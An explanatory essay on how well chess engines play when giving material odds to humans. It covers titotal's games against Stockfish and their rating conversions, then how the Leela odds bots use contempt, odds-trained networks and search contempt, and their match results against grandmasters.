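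Two bishops are worth 6 points on this count and a rook 5, yet titotal did much better when Stockfish was missing its bishops, because bishops matter earlier in the game. A rook starts in the corner behind its own pawns and is usually most useful in the endgame, so an engine without one can play the opening at almost full strength while its opponent's extra rook stands idle. By the time titotal had exchanged enough pieces to bring the extra rook into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Bishops come out early, so an engine without them lacks much of its attacking power from the start.

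In one of the rook-odds games, titotal still had an extra pawn and a rook against a knight. titotal saw that Stockfish's knight was threatening to attack king and rook at once, and moved the rook away. The new square allowed a knight check followed by the same double attack from a bishop. Only one retreat would have kept the advantage.

The conventional count also undervalues the bishops, as a reader replying to titotal pointed out. Two bishops cover squares of both colours and are worth more together than separately. By the Leela team's values, the pair is worth 2.4 points more than a rook, over twice the difference on the conventional count.

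### Turning the scores into ratings

titotal converted each score into an equivalent rating, the rating of a player who would do equally well against Stockfish from an even start. For a score of E, the formula puts that player 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)) points above Stockfish, or below it if the result is negative.

| Handicap | Games | Score used | titotal's equivalent rating | Rating by the formula |
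|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 50 | 2% | 2750 | 2873 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | 3549 | 3549 |
| Queen | 10 | 90% | 3900 | 3931 |

Two of the three conversions are correct. The rook-odds figure of 2750 is more than 100 points too low, because it corresponds to a score of 1%. Counting the draw as half a point raises titotal's score to 3% and the equivalent rating to about 2945. Subtracting titotal's own rating of 1100 gives the value of each handicap: about 1,850 rating points for the rook, 2,450 for the two bishops and 2,830 for the queen.

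Those values are less precise than they look. Four games at two-bishop odds are compatible with any winning chance from 7% to 93%, so the equivalent rating could be anywhere from about 3100 to 4000. The ten queen-odds games are compatible with ratings from about 3600 to 4600, which overlaps the two-bishop range. The rook series ended with the first win, which can inflate the measured winning rate. A player whose true winning chance was only 1% would have about a 40% chance of winning within 50 games, and the measured rate would then be at least 2%.

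titotal was also learning throughout. Dozens of games against the same engine teach a person which exchanges work and which traps to expect, while Stockfish started every game knowing nothing about the earlier ones. Smerdon had counted on this in his own match, reminding himself after the first loss that he should improve from game to game and Komodo would not. The rook score therefore averages a beginner at odds chess with someone who had practised it for weeks or at least for dozens of games, and a single rating of 1100 describes neither very well.

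Even that 1100 is uncertain. It came from an online calculator that converts Lichess ratings to the FIDE scale, and a reader who used another converter got about 1000 from titotal's blitz rating and 1200 from the rapid rating. Stockfish's 3549 rating also may not apply when the engine has only one second a move. The time limit probably mattered little at queen odds, where titotal still won easily after giving the engine more time and depth, but titotal reports no such check for the other two handicaps.

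The formula is the least reliable part of this estimate. Sonas compared it with real games only for gaps of up to 900 points, and here it is applied to gaps nearly three times as large. Nobody will play the millions of even games needed to check whether an 1100 player wins one in 1.3 million against Stockfish. If the true chance is one in a billion, the rook is worth over 1,000 points more than the table implies. At the other end, a player rated 3931 would score 90% against Stockfish in even games. Chess may well be a draw with perfect play, and top engines may already be good enough to draw most games against a perfect player. If so, no player could score 90% against Stockfish.

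The scores can also be used to estimate the rating of a player who would be an even match for Stockfish at each handicap. titotal's 50% score at two-bishop odds gives a break-even rating of 1100. The 3% score at rook odds gives about 1700, and the 90% score at queen odds gives about 720. These estimates apply the formula only across gaps of a few hundred points, and they don't depend on Stockfish's rating.

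Kaufman's own break-even ratings were 1600 for a rook, 1400 for two knights and 1000 for a queen. Stockfish was more than 1,100 points stronger than Kaufman, yet it seems to have been only slightly better at giving a rook and distinctly worse at giving a queen. Kaufman's figures are for rapid games, and titotal mentions no clock, so extra thinking time may explain some of the difference, though it is still hard to see how so large an advantage in skill could disappear.

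### How Stockfish plays when it is losing

The main objection in the replies to titotal offers an explanation. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming that its opponent will respond with the best ones. This works well in an even game, but an engine that starts without its queen will lose to best play whatever it does, and the move that delays the loss longest against a perfect opponent may be easy for an amateur to answer.

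Suppose Stockfish is well behind and can choose between two moves. One exchanges rooks and leaves it eight pawns behind. The other keeps the rooks on and sets a trap, which leaves it ten pawns behind if the opponent finds the right reply and one pawn behind otherwise. Suppose also that 40% of players rated 1100 miss that reply. Stockfish assumes the right reply, so it compares −8 with −10 and exchanges rooks. A player who knew how often such opponents miss the reply would compare −8 with an average of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−1), or −6.4, and would set the trap.

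When giving odds, strong human players routinely keep pieces on the board, complicate the position and choose moves that are hard to answer. titotal's strategy of exchanging pieces met little resistance because the engine did not especially avoid exchanges. A reader who practised winning endgames against Stockfish described an extreme case in which its king would run far from the action to postpone checkmate by a few moves, which left the rest of its position undefended and made the win easier.

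Kaufman had noticed the problem in 2016. In the first game against Nakamura, Komodo made an exchange that let Nakamura draw easily. Kaufman, in a note printed by ChessBase, blamed the engine's assumption that its opponent would find whatever it calculated. Komodo Monte Carlo was better in this respect, and Vachier-Lagrave expected it to avoid exchanges.

Some results from human play support the objection. Readers pointed to two grandmasters who gave up their queens in the opening of every game on Chess.com and still climbed the site's ratings, Nakamura to 2500 and Aman Hambleton to 2100. Their opponents were far stronger than titotal. The games were easier than true queen odds. Hambleton, for instance, got a pawn for his queen and usually forced the enemy king onto an awkward square. The games were also fast, and opponents who expected an ordinary game had no chance to prepare. Still, these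 results make it plausible that a grandmaster would have beaten titotal at queen odds more often than Stockfish did.

A second criticism, from the commenter Gwern, is that Stockfish evaluates these positions unreliably because its developers tune it on enormous numbers of games from normal positions, in which neither side starts without a queen. Unreliable evaluation would weaken Stockfish's play even if it allowed for human mistakes, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of not allowing for them.

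If the critics are right, titotal's scores are a lower limit on what a player of Stockfish's strength could do. Such a player should be at least even with someone rated about 1700 when giving a rook, and could perhaps give a rook to a master. The experiment sets no upper limit, so it doesn't show how much material 2,449 points of skill are worth. Smerdon's 5–1 result has the same limitation, since it shows what a knight was worth against Komodo as Kaufman had set it up.

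The comparison between handicaps is more reliable, because the same person played the same engine each time. titotal lost almost every game with an extra rook but won nine out of ten with an extra queen. An engine that was better at setting traps would do better at both handicaps, but the extra queen would still be a bigger advantage than the extra rook. There must also be some handicap that no skill can overcome, since a lone king cannot give checkmate. titotal took the experiment as evidence that intelligence can't make up for every shortage of resources, which is certainly true in chess. How large a handicap an engine can overcome against a human depends on how well it can exploit human mistakes. One commenter suggested finding out by training a model on online games to predict what players of a given rating will do, and having the engine use those predictions to choose its moves.

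## How the Leela odds bots were built to give odds

Volunteers have since built engines that work much as that commenter suggested. Their odds bots play on Lichess, and most play at a single handicap, such as a knight, a rook or a queen. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bots' developers work independently of the main Leela project but start from its engine and networks. Between 2023 and 2025 they changed how the engine evaluates positions, then the network itself, and then the search.

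### How Leela chooses a move

Leela uses a neural network that learned chess from games the engine played against itself. For any position, the network produces an evaluation and a probability for each legal move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. The evaluation gives separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the move probabilities to choose which moves to examine first.

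The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position, or node, at a time. It starts from the current position, follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not seen, and has the network evaluate that position. It then adds the result to a running average for every move along the way. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives the rule for each step, which is to follow the move with the highest value of

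Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant.

Suppose N is 100 and c is 2. A move with a probability of 60% has had 80 visits and averages 0.10, so its total is about 0.25. Another move with a probability of 5% has had 3 visits and averages 0.05, so its total is 0.30 and it gets the next visit. The rule thus lets the search return to moves with few visits, but the average matters more as visits accumulate. After the search, Leela normally plays the move with the most visits.

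An early match against grandmaster Andrew Tang shows why the network needs the search. Leela captured on d4 with its queen. Its network gave that move 90%, and gave only 10% to the bishop check that refuted it. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* estimates that a quarter of a second of search would have prevented the blunder.

On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it concentrates on the opponent's strongest reply. Leela therefore avoided any trap that a perfect opponent would see through, a weakness it shared with Stockfish in odds games.

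An ordinary network also had trouble with the positions themselves, because it learns from games that begin with all the pieces and has little experience of openings in which some are missing. The Leela Chess Zero team found that play got worse quickly as they removed more material, and that missing bishops caused the most trouble. The network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence", and it neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created.

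### Play that cannot be exploited and play that exploits

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain what the odds bots do differently. A player who picks at random, choosing each option a third of the time, has an expected score of 50% against anyone. The player is safe from exploitation but can't take advantage of a bad opponent.

Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always chooses paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for a score of 62.5%. That is 12.5 points above an even score, but an opponent who notices the pattern can switch to scissors and win every game.

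Ordinary chess engines play safe, which protects a probable draw in an even position. An engine that starts without its queen has no draw to protect, because every move loses in theory. Its moves differ only in how likely a real opponent is to go wrong, so playing for mistakes risks much less than it would in an even game.

### Contempt

The first change was a setting called contempt, the usual computer-chess term for treating the opponent as weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a version in which the user enters a playing strength and a rating gap, and the program adjusts the network's chances of a win, a draw and a loss to match. A larger gap makes Leela play more sharply. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares the setting to telling Leela that the opponent is rated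 400 points lower and asking for openings that give the best winning chances.

This discourages exchanges, as an example shows. Suppose the network gives Leela a 5% chance of winning and a 15% chance of drawing in a crowded position, for an expected score of 12.5%. If Leela exchanges pieces to reach an ending, the chances become 2% and 28%, for a score of 16%. Against an equal opponent, Leela should exchange. A much weaker opponent will make many more mistakes in the crowded position, but only a few more in the ending. The adjusted scores might be 50% and 27.5%, so Leela should keep the pieces on.

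The first knight-odds bot used an ordinary network with the contempt setting. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* lists the assumed strengths as 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human. The best settings for larger handicaps were much the same. The developers concluded that, whatever the size of the handicap, contempt helped mainly by producing sensible openings and avoiding forced exchanges.

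Contempt changes the evaluations but not the network's move probabilities. A risky move with a low probability still gets few visits at first, so the team recommended searching at least 10,000 nodes. Contempt also did not fix the problem with missing bishops, and it accounted only for the opponent being weaker, not for which mistakes people tend to make.

### Networks trained on odds games

From 2024, volunteers trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the method for knight odds. Leela played without a knight, using contempt, against an engine that imitated strong human players. The volunteers then continued training an existing Leela network on those games.

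Kaufman tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (December 2025), he writes that training took between 100,000 and 500,000 games, depending on the network. Training from scratch would have taken millions. AlphaZero, the program whose design Leela follows, trained on 44 million games, by Joshi's count.

Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the training games, explained in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. On the opponent's turns, its move probabilities predict what a person would play. Its evaluations reflect how games against human-like opponents ended, so if such opponents usually mishandle a position that they should win, the network learns to rate it as promising for Leela.

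Kaufman also confirms reports that the project used Maia, at least at first. He names Maia 1900, Maia 2200 and two networks called Elite 1 and Elite 2 as the early human models, and says members of the group later made their own. He adds that he was not involved in that part of the work.

Maia is a network of the same type as Leela's, but its developers trained it on Lichess games between people to predict the move a person would play, including mistakes. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia predicts the exact move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish. Because Maia misses nearly half of human moves even at its best, the odds networks learned to beat a rough imitation of people. Only games against people can show how well that training carries over to human opponents.

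The new networks had been trained on many positions with pieces missing, so they handled such positions better, especially when several pieces were gone. They also proposed suitable moves from the start, so the bots no longer needed contempt and could use less search.

The queen-odds network learned to give odds only as White. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) cites a survey of games at 3+2 in which the bot's break-even rating was 160 points lower as Black. Part of this gap comes from White moving first, since the Leela team puts the difference between the colours in odds games at about 100 points.

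### Search contempt

Too much search made bots using the odds networks play worse. According to Joshi, results improved as the bots searched more nodes, but past a certain number they began to play like ordinary engines. The developers therefore capped the search at around 800 nodes per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. The first knight-odds bot searched about 25,000 nodes a second, and at that speed 800 nodes take about three-hundredths of a second.

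The cause was again the search's focus on the opponent's best reply. The odds network might correctly predict that a person would overlook a refutation, but a long enough search finds the refutation and gives it most of the visits, which overrides the prediction. Kaufman announced the remedy in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, describing the fault as "seeing too many potential good moves for the odds-receiver".

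Joshi's remedy, which the bots adopted in February 2025, is called search contempt. At Leela's own turns, the search works as before. At each of the opponent's turns, it follows the usual rule until the position reaches a fixed limit of visits. After that, it picks replies at random, each with a probability equal to its share of the visits up to the limit. In the code's documentation, *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, amjshl gives 28 as a limit that works well for queen odds and interprets the limit as the number of nodes the opponent searches. A stronger opponent calls for a higher limit.

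Suppose Leela's search is evaluating a trap. Of the first 28 visits to the opponent's replies, 14 went to the natural capture, 10 to a retreat and 4 to the refutation. Leela's expected scores after these replies are 70%, 50% and 5%. Search contempt freezes each reply's share of the visits, so the trap is worth (14 × 70 + 10 × 50 + 4 × 5)/28, or about 54%. In an ordinary search, the refutation would receive a growing share of the visits, and the trap's value would fall towards 5%. If the best quiet move has an expected score of 20%, Leela would set the trap with search contempt but play the quiet move with ordinary search.

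Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

If we treat these percentages as expected scores, search contempt adds about 110 Elo points at 100 nodes, 160 at 800 and 450 at 20,000. The exact figures are uncertain because Joshi, who invented the method, does not identify the opponent or give the number of games. He also reports a gain of about 150 points against people online, close to the test result at 800 nodes.

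The method can go wrong when its model of the opponent is inaccurate. By April 2025 the queen-odds bot's model of the opponent was limited to searching 40 nodes, so it missed replies that a real player may find. Kaufman thought this limit was the likely cause of the bot's occasional one-move blunders. The programmers have since reserved part of the search for the ordinary method, to catch most of these blunders.

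The results can also make weaker players look better than they are. In Leela Chess Zero's report on the Jerusalem tournament, Kaufman explains that the bot assumes its opponent is good enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so it will often allow an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws in games they would probably have lost.

The original problem has not entirely gone away. McGowan wrote in December 2025 that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops setting traps. One possible fix, drawn from attacks on the Go program KataGo, is to have the human model run its own small search at each of the opponent's turns, without access to what Leela's search has already found.

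### A worse move that can win more often

Joshi describes a position in which search contempt chose a losing move by design, in a game the engine played against itself with all the pieces on the board and a limit of only five visits. White could have kept the game level by moving a rook to d1, which has an evaluation of 0.0, or an expected score of 50%. Instead, White pushed a pawn to d6, which has an evaluation of −0.82 against accurate play, or an expected score of 9%.

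The network initially evaluated the position after the pawn move at 0.004, almost exactly level. One move later, its evaluation was still only −0.34. An opponent who looked at the position briefly would therefore have little idea that it was winning.

Whether such a move is worth playing depends on how often the opponent misses the refutation and on how good the other moves are. Suppose White scores 80% whenever Black misses it. From the level position, the pawn move is better than the rook move only if Black misses the refutation at least 58% of the time. If White had started the game a piece down and the best quiet move scored only 10%, the same trap would be worth setting even if Black missed the refutation just 1.5% of the time.

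Joshi's other experiments show the disadvantage of search contempt in even games. When the engine played itself using ordinary search and its most accurate settings, only about one game in 20 had a winner. With search contempt and the five-visit limit, at least half the games did, with both sides taking risks that a good opponent could punish.

Against people, the bots often take risks by avoiding exchanges of pieces. Lichess shows a position in which Leela, playing Black, retreats a knight to avoid an exchange. The retreat is plainly not the best move, and an opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish it, but such moves often work against people. Lichess gives no count of results, so Joshi's table is better evidence. In it, search contempt won far more games than ordinary search with the same number of nodes.

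Leela took similar risks before the odds networks existed, as in a bullet game from March 2024 that Sadler annotated. Leela started without a knight against a player rated 2712 on Lichess. On its tenth move, it offered a pawn as well. Black's knight took the pawn and then had to retreat when Leela's queen attacked it. Leela used the time to push its h-pawn, which forced Black's bishop back to its starting square. By move 18, Leela was still a knight and a pawn behind, but Sadler writes that "you have to look carefully to notice it". Black's pieces had little room, and the king had not castled.

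### Greater strength or a better goal

An engine can do better at odds by getting stronger, meaning that its moves are closer to perfect play, or by optimizing for the right goal, which is to score well against the opponent it faces. These two causes are hard to separate in the bots' history, partly because the odds networks also made the engine more familiar with unusual positions.

No published test seems to compare an ordinary network with an odds network at equal computation. Kaufman says that the first odds networks were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone, but gives no figure. A direct comparison would still not separate the effect of familiarity with odds games from the effect of exploiting human mistakes. Separating the two would require a third network, trained on as many odds games but against a near-perfect opponent.

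Joshi's test comes closest to a controlled experiment because it changed only the search. At 800 nodes, the better goal added about 160 points with no extra computation. By comparison, Kaufman reports a gain of about 50 points against other bots when the queen-odds bot moved to a larger network. In July 2025, the bot that gives several pieces switched from a network trained at queen odds to one trained at rook odds. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman (2025) reports an average gain of about 100 points against bots that imitate people, at handicaps such as two knights. The new network was no better than the existing one at rook odds itself, so much of the gain may have come from training on a more suitable handicap.

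Joshi's table also shows that the value of extra computation depends on the goal. When the search went from 800 to 20,000 nodes, the bot lost about 80 points with ordinary search and gained about 205 with search contempt. In an even game, the same extra search would have made the engine stronger.

Giving odds well takes strength as well as a good goal. At queen odds, Kaufman had the right goal and a break-even rating of about 1000. Stockfish was far stronger, but its break-even rating was only about 720. In early 2024, before the odds networks, Leela was very strong and also used contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts its rapid performance at queen odds at about 1800 on the Lichess scale. The team's own conversions for stronger players put Lichess ratings 170 to 300 points above FIDE ratings. Even after subtracting 300, Leela is about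 500 points ahead of Kaufman and nearly 800 ahead of Stockfish.

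## What the Leela odds bots have achieved against people

The first Leela odds bot, an ordinary Leela network with the contempt setting, lost its first match against a leading grandmaster. In March 2024 David Navara played it in ten fast games, each of which the bot started without a knight. He won six, drew two and lost two, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to a newer knight-odds bot at 3+2. McShane's *Man and machine* (2025) also reports this score.

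Nakamura had planned to play three games against LeelaKnightOdds. He won the first and lost the next two, then kept playing to try for a second win but did not get one. Kaufman (2025) points out in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura still did better than his peers. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

The table lists the main results. The time controls matter only for the human players, because Leela usually takes a second or two per move whatever the limit.

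| Year | What Leela gave | Time control | Opponents | Score, Leela first | Leela's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | knight | mostly 3+2 | David Navara | 3–7 | 30% |
| 2024 | knight | 15+10 | Alex Lenderman | 15–3 | 83% |
| 2025 | knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin | 3½–4½ | 44% |
| 2025 | knight | 3+2 | Fabiano Caruana | 8½–½ | 94% |
| 2025 | knight | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 | 88% |
| 2025 | rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 9½–4½ | 68% |
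| 2025 | rook | mostly 3+2 | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44½–14½ | 75% |
| 2025 | rook | 90+30 | 17 players in Jerusalem | 22–9 | 71% |
| 2024–25 | queen | 1+0 | players rated over 3000 in Lichess bullet | 363–83 | 81% |
| 2026 | queen for a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 | 41% |
| 2026 | queen for a knight | 3+1 | Felix Xie | 32–25 | 56% |

In three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, played at the same speed as the Lenderman match, the older engine Komodo Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten, according to Marcogio9. That is a score of 33%, compared with Leela's 83% against Lenderman. If the grandmasters were about equally strong, the difference corresponds to 400 rating points. However, the Lenderman match was unofficial, and he was only one opponent.

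Benjamin beat the bot at a slower time control. According to Kaufman, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Benjamin won the first two games, and Kaufman raised the bot's search limit from 20,000 nodes to 30,000 after the third. The bot scored three points in the remaining five games, but Kaufman admitted that the improvement could be a coincidence.

The results also depend on which knight is missing. Against Benjamin, the bot alternated which knight it gave up, and it broke even without the kingside knight but lost without the queenside one. Sadler found a similar difference in early 2024, when Leela's performance rating was 2901 without the kingside knight and 2818 without the queenside knight. Nakamura played only against the bot without its kingside knight, which is the easier handicap for Leela.

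He then tried rook odds and lost again, by 9½ to 4½. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says that Nakamura expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The 14–2 score at knight odds corresponds to a lead of 338 rating points for Leela, and the 9½–4½ score at rook odds to a lead of 130, so the lead fell by about 210 points. Part of that drop came from Nakamura having White in eight of the fourteen rook games. The Leela team estimates that having White is worth 100 points in odds games, which leaves about 150 points for the change of piece. With so few games, the true figure could be a couple of hundred points higher or lower.

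Kaufman also reports that, in testing, giving odds to a bot that imitates a 2500-rated player seems about as hard as giving them to a 2500-rated human. If so, the odds networks trained against a good enough imitation of human players.

### Two prize challenges

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a match of 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds. Leela starts these games without its queen, and the opponent starts without the queenside knight. The time limit was initially 3+0, with 2+1 or 1+2 as alternatives. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters, so Kaufman allowed 3+1.

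It still took several days for anyone to win. The winner, Jeffery Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead, 20–14. Felix Xie, an international master, came next with 25–32, and nobody else was close to an even score. In more than 400 games at 3+1, the bot's performance rating was about 2614 on the FIDE classical scale.

Xiong's result is weaker evidence than it looks. If every game had a winner, a player as strong as the bot would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five, and with many players trying, some could do so by luck. Xiong also credited his score to his experience of one-minute games against the queen-odds bot. His score is therefore compatible with a break-even rating close to his own.

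The next challenge began on 21 March, at odds of two knights. The prize would go to the first titled player with an overall plus score and at least ten wins at 3+0. Kaufman considered this a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight, and expected only someone of about Xiong's strength to succeed. There seems to be no public account of a winner.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) doubted that such games prove anything, because simple oversights are common in blitz. Kaufman replied that titled players are hard to recruit for longer games with modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slower games. He expected the bot's performance to fall by several hundred points at long time controls.

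### Rook odds in classical chess

The Jerusalem tournament was held at a chess club on 29 November 2025. Nineteen strong players played 38 games against the bots on Lichess, 31 of them at rook odds. The time control was long, with 90 minutes for each player plus 30 seconds a move. The players had a reason to try hard because they were competing for prize money, and they had little opportunity to use an engine because they played in person under supervision. The rook-odds bot ran on one graphics card and faced up to 12 players at once.

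The bot won 18 of the rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. Leela Chess Zero gives the opponents' average FIDE rating as 2166 and the bot's performance rating as 2321. The bot scored 22 points to its opponents' 9, a ratio of 2.44. That corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(2.44), or 155, which added to 2166 gives 2321. With only 31 games, the score is compatible with any performance rating from about 2220 to 2460.

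The bot had a higher performance rating against the stronger players. In 17 games with titled players, it won nine, drew five and lost three, for a performance rating of 2417. The published figures imply that those opponents had an average rating of about 2290, and that the opponents in the other 14 games averaged about 2020. The bot won nine of those 14 games, drew three and lost two, for a performance rating of about 2210.

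Kaufman attributes this to weaker players being readier to accept the bot's early draws. The results don't fit that explanation very well, since the weaker group drew three of 14 games and the titled group drew five of 17. Inaccurate ratings are at least as plausible an explanation. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, so many may have been underrated. If the whole field was 100 points stronger than its ratings, the bot's performance rating was 2421. The difference between the two groups is also small enough to be due to chance.

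Few of the bot's wins came from obvious blunders. According to Kaufman, Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponent overlooked something, often when short of time. An extra rook wins easily in theory, but these players needed nearly flawless play to win. Kaufman checked their moves with Lichess's accuracy score, which rates how closely they match a strong engine's judgement. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%.

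Kaufman estimated from the event that rook odds are fair in classical chess for a player rated about 2400, and knight odds for one rated about 2600. He added 100 points to both figures for faster classical games, with 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and another 100 for games that start with the back-rank pieces shuffled.

The rook estimate is about 80 points above the measured performance, which is reasonable if the juniors were underrated. There is much less evidence for the knight estimate. The bot played only two classical games at knight odds in Jerusalem. It won both, including one against the highest-rated player there, who was rated 2463. A bot whose break-even rating was 2600 would score 69% against him, so a single win is weak evidence. Benjamin's narrow victory ten months earlier is better evidence, but the bot was upgraded several times in between.

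### What thinking time is worth

Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with the rook-odds bot's blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 of those blitz games, against opponents with an average rating of 2714. That gives it a performance rating of 2909, which is 588 points higher than in Jerusalem.

The bot hardly benefits from a longer time control, so most of the gap should come from the people playing better. Over 60 moves, 3+2 gives a player five minutes and 90+30 gives two hours, or 24 times as long. In the discussion *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025), Kaufman put the gain from tripling a player's time at roughly 200 points. At that rate, 24 times as long, or about 2.9 triplings, would be worth about 580 points. The difference between 45+30 and 90+30 would be worth about 85 points, close to Kaufman's allowance of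 100.

At 200 points per tripling, a halving is worth 126 points, a little less than the 156 in the Lichess "berserk" games.

Kaufman put the usual gap between blitz and classical play at around 500 points, so he thought that handicap games might widen it. The comparison can't establish that, because it is between leading grandmasters and much weaker players, many of them juniors. If we count only the bot's games with titled players in Jerusalem, the gap is 492 points, which is no wider than usual.

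A small change in time can matter too. In the queen-for-knight challenge, adding one second a move lowered the bot's rating by more than 100 points. Players who beat it needed over 70 moves on average, so the increment gave them more than four minutes instead of three. At 200 points per tripling of time, that would be worth only about 60 points. Players who returned to play with the extra second had gained experience, which would make the second look more valuable than it was. But a few seconds are probably worth more than usual when a player has a winning endgame and almost no time left.

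Nakamura lost his knight-odds match against Leela 14–2, a deficit of 338 rating points. Kaufman thought that a time control of 10+5 would be about fair for him, but another participant doubted that three times as much time could make up the gap. Kaufman partly agreed. He still estimated the gain from the extra time at 200 points, but he thought that 14–2 exaggerated the difference because Nakamura had resigned some games early to get on with the next. If Nakamura had been more patient, he might have lost 13–3, a deficit of 255 points. The extra time would then leave Leela 55 points ahead, with an expected score of 58%.

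Results from casual play can hide the effect of time. In Sadler's early figures for games without the queenside knight, the bot scored 92.5% in bullet, 91.7% in blitz and 93.4% in rapid. These similar scores are weak evidence that time made no difference, because different people chose each speed, there were only 61 rapid games, and scores this close to 100% are a poor measure of any difference.

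Kaufman now values the pieces in the starting position at 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, with the f-pawn as 1. On that scale, the fair handicap for an opponent rated about 2600 is roughly a queen for a knight (five units) at 3+1 and a knight (three units) in classical chess. More than twenty times as much thinking time is therefore worth about two pawns to a grandmaster.

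### How the fair handicap changes with the opponent

Kaufman's estimates for classical games fall close to a straight line. His break-even rating is 2600 for a knight, 2400 for a rook and about 2000 for two knights. On his scale, those handicaps are worth 3, 4 and 6 units, so Leela can give one more unit for each additional 200 points of rating difference. Extending the line to a handicap of zero gives a rating of 3200. If Leela's real strength against people at its usual speed is near that figure, the handicap is proportional to the rating gap over this range.

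The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. There are only three estimates, all from the same person, and the one for two knights is largely a guess that corrects for children whose ratings understate their strength. Leela also has no reliable rating against people at full material. Kaufman expects the knight-odds network would win nearly every standard game against any human, which would leave too few draws and losses to estimate a rating reliably.

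Weaker players need larger handicaps, and LeelaPieceOdds offers a range of them, from playing without two knights to playing without a queen and two rooks. The following ladder uses the Leela team's piece values and its rate of 70 rating points per point of material, with queen odds as the reference.

| Leela starts without | Points given | Break-even rating compared with queen odds |
|---|---|---|
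| two knights | 6.0 | 210 higher |
| two bishops | 7.0 | 140 higher |
| queen | 9.0 | same |
| two bishops and two knights | 13.0 | 280 lower |
| queen and rook | 13.6 | 320 lower |
| queen and two bishops | 16.0 | 490 lower |
| queen and two rooks | 18.2 | 640 lower |

On this ladder, Leela can triple its handicap, from 6 points of material to 18, against an opponent rated about 850 points lower. The team estimated its performance rating at queen odds at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control. In games slow enough for the 2000 figure to apply, an evenly matched opponent would be rated about 2210 when Leela plays without two knights and 1360 when it plays without its queen and both rooks.

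*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* estimates break-even ratings from the bot's games on Lichess. Its author sorted the games by handicap, time control and the human player's rating, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results for each handicap and took the midpoint as the break-even rating. Too few strong players had played at the smallest handicaps, so the curve had to extend beyond the data. The estimate for two knights in blitz was visibly unreliable. The author guessed that all the ratings were a couple of hundred points too high.

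One reason is that people stop playing at different times. Players who start winning often quit or move to a harder setting, while those who keep losing find it interesting and continue. Suppose two players have the same rating. One scores 7 out of 10 and moves on, and the other scores 30 out of 100. Their average score is 50%, but together they have 37 points from 110 games, or 34%. Pooling their games this way would alone raise the bot's apparent strength by nearly 120 points. In the results for games the bot started without its queen and both rooks, one user with more than a thousand games caused a spike in one rating band.

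Other habits help the bot. People tend to copy its fast play, so they use less of their time than they would against a person. The games are also unrated, so players lose no rating points by resigning a difficult position and starting again. These biases affect the absolute ratings more than the order of the handicaps. If the biases were the same at every handicap, the differences between handicaps would still be right, but players who receive odds of two knights may well behave differently from those who need a queen and two rooks.

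Individual reports can be biased the other way. One commenter with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 played roughly 70 games at queen odds and stopped once their score passed 50%. Stopping when ahead tends to overstate a player's strength.

Another commenter had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess. After several losses at queen odds, they played Leela without its bishops and knights and won after about nine attempts, one of which ended in stalemate. They expected to lose if Leela instead lacked its queen and a rook, even though those pieces are nominally worth slightly more. When Leela has only a queen and two rooks, exchanging one or two of them leaves it few ways to create difficulties for its opponent. The number of pieces therefore matters as well as their total value, so a single points scale cannot fully measure a handicap.

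### Rating points per pawn

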